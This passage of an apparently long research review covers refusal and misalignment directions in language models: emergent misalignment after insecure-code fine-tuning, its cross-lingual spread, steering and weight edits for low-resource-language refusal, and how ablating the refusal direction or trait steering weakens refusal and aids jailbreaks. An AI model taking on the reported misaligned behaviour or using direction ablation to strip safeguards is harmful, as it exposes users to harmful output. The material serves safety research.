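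v = mean(fine-tuned model) − mean(original model)

This vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed on those prompts, whether or not it relates to misalignment. He also measured a narrower behaviour, *code spillover*, which is the number of replies to 115 prompts that contain code or references to insecure programming. He describes the prompts as non-coding, although 15 of them belong to a coding category. This measure would count a harmless function written in answer to a question about friendship as misaligned, but would miss a reply that praises a dictator in plain prose.

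Syed used ridge regression to map each direction into the other models and subtracted it there. The table shows how many fewer of the 115 replies contained code.

| Target model | Own direction | From Qwen | From Gemma | From Ministral | From Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 | – | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama | 51 | 46 | 23 | 13 | – |
| Ministral | 38 | 25 | 20 | – | 0 |
| Gemma | 21 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

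Six of the 12 mapped directions reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 replies, or 11 to 40 percentage points. The smallest reductions may be partly due to chance, because Llama's spillover varied between 72 and 83 replies across runs without steering. Gemma's direction worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own direction did.

Syed repeated each successful transfer with three kinds of control: a random vector of the same size, a vector perpendicular to the mapped one, and a mapped vector from the wrong layer or source. He counted a control as matching the mapped vector if it achieved at least half the reduction. Random vectors met this threshold in all six cases and perpendicular vectors in five. So the mapped vectors change behaviour, but there is little evidence that they do so by carrying information about misalignment from one model to another. Syed draws the same conclusion and suggests that the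 target models are simply sensitive to being pushed at that layer.

The models' own directions performed much better. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and perpendicular vectors changed at most two replies. In Gemma, one of the four random vectors matched the real direction's effect.

### What the failed controls can and cannot show

In Llama, random vectors removed at most two replies with code in the test of Llama's own direction, but at least 23 in the test of the direction mapped from Qwen. Both tests used the same layer, and each random vector matched the size of the direction under test. The most likely explanation is that the mapped vectors were much longer, so their random counterparts were longer too and had a larger effect. If so, the experiment may have missed smaller sizes at which a mapped vector works and a random one doesn't. Repeating it with every vector at the length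 of Llama's own direction would settle this.

The choice of layer is another weakness. Syed applied all the directions at the final layer, and apparently only at the last token of the prompt. No later layer processes the result, so the intervention can directly change only the first token of the reply, and any other changes must follow from that token. If the misaligned models often begin their replies with code, any vector large enough to change the first token would reduce spillover, which could explain why the random vectors reduced it.

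The control for content is doubtful too. Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code with the same settings and found that the resulting direction separated the original and fine-tuned activations with an effect size of zero, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. He takes this as proof that the direction reflects the insecure content. But an effect size of zero means that fine-tuning on thousands of secure-code examples hardly moved the average activation. That would be surprising, and the secure-code fine-tuning may not have been active when he recorded the activations. Until someone checks, the direction could represent a general tendency to write code.

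The mapped directions were somewhat better at separating activations than at changing behaviour. After mapping, the source direction separated the target's original and fine-tuned activations with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs. However, two of those 11 had confidence intervals from below 25% to 97%, and in several pairs with high accuracy the direction had no effect on behaviour. For example, Llama's direction was 80% accurate in Ministral but did not change its behaviour when Syed subtracted it.

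These experiments don't establish that misalignment directions transfer across model families, but they don't rule it out either. Earlier mapping studies used other layers and other behaviours. Their random controls were weak or missing, which now looks like a more serious problem, because the reduction of 46 replies in Syed's experiment would have seemed convincing without such controls.

### Model size

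Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether misalignment after fine-tuning depends on model size. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code.

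Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B were misaligned in both training runs. Three other models were misaligned in one run. The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67, but it depends on a few very large models. Two of the 13 data points are the base and chat versions of the same DeepSeek model, and another is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

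By contrast, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment across model sizes, including in very small models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Turner and colleagues used bad advice, and all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. Haseeb and Tahir's misaligned models also learned from bad advice, and they have only 3 billion parameters. Size still mattered with the medical data, where its correlation with severity rose to 0.90. However, the test includes questions about human safety, so some of the measured misalignment is close to what the models learned directly.

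Syed's results need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's, even though his models are even smaller and learned from insecure code. He measured code spillover, and a small model can learn to put code everywhere without developing the violent or power-seeking answers that Schreiber and Goldstein were looking for.

Training on insecure code can also misalign models well below 200 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues found one of their strongest effects in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues got harmful answers from models of 27 to 32 billion parameters trained on insecure code. Training length may explain part of the difference between these results and those of Schreiber and Goldstein, who trained every model for 43 steps. In their runs, misalignment usually appeared only after the model had learned most of the coding task, and a smaller model might need more steps to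 reach that point.

These results describe behaviour, so the trend in severity doesn't show whether small and large models use corresponding directions. None of these studies transferred a misalignment direction from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The trend also makes directions harder to extract from small models that barely become misaligned on a given dataset, because they produce few misaligned answers to extract them from.

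### Training in one language and testing in others

Researchers have also begun to test whether misalignment learned in English appears in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a multilingual model family with 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure English text. Misalignment appeared, to different degrees, in all eight languages tested: English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

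The work also reports what looks like a shared misalignment direction. Misalignment spread most strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with that direction. This evidence covers internal representations as well as behaviour, but it is a correlation across eight languages. Languages with more overlap may be those the model handles better, and a model needs some command of a language to give a coherent harmful answer in it. Showing that the direction causes the misalignment would require extracting it from English answers, ablating it while the model answers in Hausa or Yoruba, and comparing the result with that of ablating random vectors.

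Misalignment is also hard to judge in Tiny Aya because its replies are often confused. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that before any fine-tuning, about 30% of Tiny Aya Global's replies to harmful prompts that mixed languages were confused, compared with about 45% for models fine-tuned in English. Prompts in a single language may cause less confusion, but a study of misalignment in Yoruba still needs to report how many answers made sense.

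This experiment also needs a benign fine-tune for comparison. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on benign data translated into nine languages. The effect on safety depended on both the training language and the test language. Some of the harm that appears in Hausa after fine-tuning on bad English text might therefore also appear after fine-tuning on benign English text. Subtracting the effect of the benign fine-tune from that of the bad one, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with secure and insecure code, would isolate the part that comes from the bad examples.

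## Reusing a direction to repair or monitor a model

If a model's activations represent a Swahili request as harmful but the model answers it anyway, a developer may be able to restore refusal without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to determine whether to add or remove the refusal direction for each prompt, to keep the model from refusing harmless requests too.

### Deciding when to steer

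The classifier is a probe on the last token of the prompt, at the layer where ablating the high-resource direction lowered refusal most. Aziz and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. In each of the ten high-resource languages, compute the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts and scale it to length 1.
2. Find ten perpendicular vectors that span these directions. The dot products of a prompt's activation with them give ten numbers, z.
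3. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and gives a score g = wᵀz + c that is higher for harmful prompts.
4. Choose a threshold τ for the target language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The classifier flags a prompt as harmful if g > τ.

Ten directions span at most ten dimensions, so this "rank-10 subspace" discards nothing. Because the score is linear, it still depends only on the activation's component along one vector, and the extra dimensions only give the regression more freedom to choose that vector. Going from one dimension to ten raised the average F1, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81.

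According to the paper's text, the researchers set the threshold on the target-language examples alone, but in the algorithm listing they first pool those examples with the high-resource training data. The text is probably right, because 64 target-language examples among about 4,000 could hardly have changed the results as much as they did.

The intervention takes place at the same layer and continues while the model writes its reply. It adds λr̂ to flagged prompts, where r̂ is the pooled high-resource direction, and ablates r̂ from the rest. The added amount comes from scores in the high-resource languages:

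λ = (75th percentile of harmful scores) − (25th percentile of harmless scores)

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, λ exceeds the difference between their means by about 1.35σ. The same λ is used for every low-resource language, which avoids tuning it for each one, although the strength at which refusal peaks varies between resource tiers.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, λ would be 2 + 1.35 × 0.5 ≈ 2.7. Suppose the classifier uses only the first coordinate and flags second-language requests that score above 1.0. Every flagged request ends up above 3.7, past the refusal threshold of 2. The model then refuses 88% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, the same rates as if we shifted every prompt by 1.0. Deciding prompt by prompt is therefore no better than shifting every prompt if the classifier uses only the component that the intervention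 changes. To improve on these rates, the classifier has to use a vector that separates harmful and harmless prompts more cleanly.

### Gains in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues measured *selectivity*, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. They compared their method with two existing ones, CAST and AdaSteer. CAST adds a vector when a prompt's activation is similar enough to a "condition" vector. AdaSteer combines two directions whose strengths depend on the prompt. The table gives average selectivity, in percentage points, over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

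| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier, with 32 + 32 target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, matched data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

With target-language examples, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Most of the extra refusals of harmless prompts came from Qwen, whose rate in Sinhala, for example, rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

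The margin over CAST and AdaSteer is less impressive than it looks, because neither method did better than no intervention. AdaSteer's average selectivity was about 29 points with its own released training data but fell to 6.8 when the researchers refitted it on data from the benchmark used for testing. More relevant data shouldn't make a method that much worse, so the adaptation may be at fault. The row with no intervention is the more reliable comparison.

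When the classifier had only high-resource data, Llama's refusal of harmful requests in Khmer dropped from 45% to 25%. The classifier evidently labelled many harmful requests as harmless, so the method removed the direction from them and cancelled refusals Llama would have given. A version that only adds the direction would avoid this problem, but it would also lose reductions in refusals of harmless prompts, such as Gemma's drop from 30% to 20% in Yoruba with the same classifier.

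The method added 0.7% to generation time in Gemma, 1.8% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama for 128-token replies, compared with 3% to 14% for the adapted versions of CAST and AdaSteer.

Its effect on general ability is less certain. Average scores on Global-MMLU, the translated multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.6 points. But Qwen and Gemma were already close to guessing in these languages, so their scores could hardly have fallen even if the models had been damaged. Testing the models in a language they handle well, or comparing the quality of their harmless replies, would be more informative.

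### What a better threshold can't fix

The model can still answer a harmful request, either because the classifier misses it or because adding the direction doesn't stop the model from answering. The table groups all the harmful test prompts in the six languages by outcome, for the classifier with target-language examples.

| Classifier and reply | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, refused | 59.2% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
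| Flagged, still answered | 25.3% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| Missed, refused anyway | 3.4% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Missed, answered | 12.0% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

Classifier errors account for 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures. In Qwen, 67.8% of the remaining failures are requests that the classifier flagged but the model answered anyway. Llama's remaining failures are split about equally between these two types.

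These figures give a rough ceiling for recalibration. Suppose the classifier flagged every harmful request, and those it now misses responded to the added direction as the flagged ones did. Refusal would rise from 91% to 99% in Gemma, from 48% to 61% in Llama and from 63% to 70% in Qwen.

In another experiment, Aziz and colleagues added the direction to every prompt without using the classifier. They tested this on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related regional languages. Refusal rose from 6% to 72% in Qwen and from 16% to 62% in Llama. Changing the classifier's threshold could not have raised refusal further at that strength, because every prompt already received the direction.

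The model may still answer some flagged requests because the steering strength is wrong for them, or because refusal in those languages depends partly on something other than this direction. Some of the answers may also be worthless, since the researchers told their automatic judge to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. In Amharic, Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful prompts after the classifier had flagged them, yet it scores near chance on the Amharic exam. Reading a sample of those replies would show how many contain usable harmful content. If few do, the figures overstate both the remaining risk and the model's usefulness to Amharic speakers.

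### The classifier as a monitor

A developer could also use the classifier only to flag requests, without changing the activations. This avoids the side effects of steering and can still catch requests on which steering fails.

A classifier calibrated on examples from one low-resource language sometimes works in others. In Gemma, classifiers calibrated on one language had an average F1 of 0.91 both in that language and in the others. In Llama, the average fell from 0.80 in the same language to 0.63 in the others, so Llama would need examples in each language. The classifiers also did worse on harms without obvious vocabulary. On IndoSafety, most errors involved leaks of private information, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots.

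Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor with high selectivity can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 2% of ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 1,000 requests produce an average of 0.9 correct flags and about 20 false ones, so about 4% of the flags are correct. That might be good enough to trigger a slower second check, but not to refuse automatically. Benign requests that resemble harmful ones produce far more false alarms in low-resource languages, so a monitor also needs testing on such requests in those languages.

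### Changing the weights instead

Other researchers have tried to extend refusal to more languages by editing or training the model itself.

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) covered 12 languages, including Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. For each language, they looked for the attention heads that help the model do simple tasks, such as naming opposites. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's to get a "harm vector". They then subtracted this vector from the original model, but only in the selected heads, which changed about 3% of the model's parameters.

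The researchers also tried one shared set of heads for all languages. On MultiJail, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful replies from 42% to 19% on average in five high-resource languages and from 39% to 23% in the three low-resource ones. For Phi 3.5, a smaller model, harmful replies fell from 20% to 4% in the high-resource languages but only from 22% to 19% in the low-resource ones, and on their own benchmark it got worse in several languages. MMLU scores hardly changed. The method needs task data in every language and a copy of the model trained to be harmful. The starting rates are uncertain, because the paper's text says low-resource rates are often above 60%, while its table for the same models gives 5% to 52%.

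Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculated an edit directly, without training. They selected individual units, or neurons, that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Then they looked for a weight change Δ that makes harmful requests in other languages activate those neurons as the English versions do:

minimise ‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖X₀Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

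Here X holds the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other languages, D is how far the neurons' activations are from the English ones, and X₀ holds the inputs for harmless requests. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

Δ = (XᵀX + γX₀ᵀX₀ + λI)⁻¹XᵀD

This is the ridge regression used to map activations between models, with an extra penalty for any change on harmless requests. Liang and colleagues then reduced Δ to a low-rank matrix so that it wouldn't fit noise in a small set of examples.

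The tests covered eight languages and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and compared the edit with a training method from *MPO* (2025). That method trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones in other languages as strongly as it does in its dominant language. The table gives the number of unsafe replies to 313 harmful prompts.

| Model and language | Original | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
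|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

Bengali stayed weak after the edit, and Hebrew got slightly worse in both Llama models tested. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy in maths and general knowledge fell by less than half a point, but some smaller models lost two points or more. The edit also depends heavily on the examples used to make it. With only one of the two sets of anchor prompts, Llama 3.2 1B's maths accuracy fell from 18.6% to 0.1%, and its rate of unsafe replies rose from 28% to 69%.

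*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to ordinary safety training that rewards similar activations for the same request in different languages. The languages used were English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. The method needs translated prompts but no answers in the other languages, which helps considerably when nobody has written safe answers in a language such as Pashto.

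For each request, they project the activation at the last prompt token in every language, scale the results to length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix. If the columns all point the same way, the matrix has only one non-zero singular value. The added loss is:

L = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss favours it. For two languages with a cosine of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), so the loss falls as c rises from 0 towards 1.

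Bu and colleagues report that training brought safety in all the languages to a level comparable with English, with limited effect on general ability. A weakness of the loss is that it has no term to keep different requests apart. Because the projection is trained along with the model, it could in principle lower the loss by giving every request the same output. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model has aligned its languages, so the evidence has to come from its replies. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues take a related approach, aligning safety at the middle layers, where meaning shapes the activations more than language does.

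These methods can't be ranked against classifier-guided steering because the models, languages and benchmarks differ. Their main measures are harmful replies and general ability. Neither directly counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything in Bengali would get a perfect safety score.

### Steering for one trait can change refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making them less sycophantic. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how such steering affects refusal in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They extracted vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness from multiple-choice questions, then added them while the models responded to 100 harmful requests.

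Without any jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer by less than 15 percentage points, but steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised it from 4% to 42%. Combined with simple jailbreak templates, steering raised the share by up to 57 points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others.

A trait vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted its effect on jailbreaks better than the trait's name did. In five of the six models, vectors pointing away from the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, and the cosine with that direction explained at least 85% of the variation between traits for one of the templates. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relationship. These are correlations over few traits, about nine per model judging by the reported p-values.

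Li and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction from each trait vector before steering. The average change in unsafe answers shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, though it should have disappeared if the overlap caused the whole effect. The cosine may partly reflect overlap with other refusal directions, or later layers may rebuild the removed component. Either way, projecting out one direction isn't enough to make steering safe, and a developer who steers a model for tone should test its refusals again afterwards.

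### A shared direction is also a shared weakness

When a direction works across languages, a developer can use it to repair refusal in many of them, but removing it weakens refusal in all of them. Anyone with a model's weights can intervene on its activations, so a shared direction is a single point of failure in an open-weight model. A repair that isn't built into the weights offers little protection, because people who download the weights can run the model without it.

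Edits to the weights stay in the model. Banerjee and colleagues tested theirs by ablating the refusal direction in both the original and edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In low-resource languages, the original model then gave harmful replies to 61% of MultiJail prompts and the edited model to 36%, so the edit still helped but didn't make the model safe. Training that builds several refusal directions may be a better defence, since removing one would leave others in place.

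All these repairs need access to activations or weights, which a company serving a closed model has but its customers usually don't. Customers can instead use a separate guard model that reads the text of requests and replies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites several multilingual guard models, including MrGuard and LionGuard 2. Customers can also translate requests into English first, though Liang and colleagues point out that the translation can lose the harmful intent.

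### Choosing between reuse and retraining

A direction that works in one setting gives a developer five main options in another. The results of a few tests in the new setting can narrow them down:

| Test result in the new setting | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| The direction separates harmful from harmless requests at the old threshold, and adding or ablating it changes refusal | Reuse it unchanged |
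| It separates them, but the scores have shifted | Recalibrate the threshold |
| The new model has different coordinates, and a mapped direction works better than random vectors sent through the same map | Map it |
| The old direction fails, but one extracted in the new setting works on fresh prompts | Extract it anew |
| No direction separates harmful requests from similar benign ones, or the model answers flagged requests at every strength | Retrain |

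Recalibration clearly suits Gemma in Swahili, because the model refuses almost every request that the classifier flags. Qwen in Amharic needs more than recalibration, and its Amharic probably has to improve before anyone works on its refusals. Reusing the English direction makes more sense for a language like Tajik, in which the model refuses too rarely to provide a good direction of its own.

Mapping a direction from another model is often unnecessary. Fitting a map requires running many prompts through the new model and recording its activations, and a developer who can do that can usually extract a direction directly, often from fewer prompts. A map is more useful when the new model rarely shows the behaviour, leaving little to extract from, or when the developer doesn't want to run harmful prompts on it.

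For misalignment directions, extracting anew is the safer default, since ablating one fine-tune's direction in another can make the second model worse.

Whichever option a developer chooses, 32 examples of each kind may be enough to set a threshold but not to verify it. If a threshold catches 29 of 32 harmful requests, the 95% interval for its true catch rate is about 76% to 97%, and it is wider if the same examples were used to set the threshold. Verifying the threshold takes a few hundred separate prompts, including benign requests that resemble harmful ones, preferably written by native speakers.
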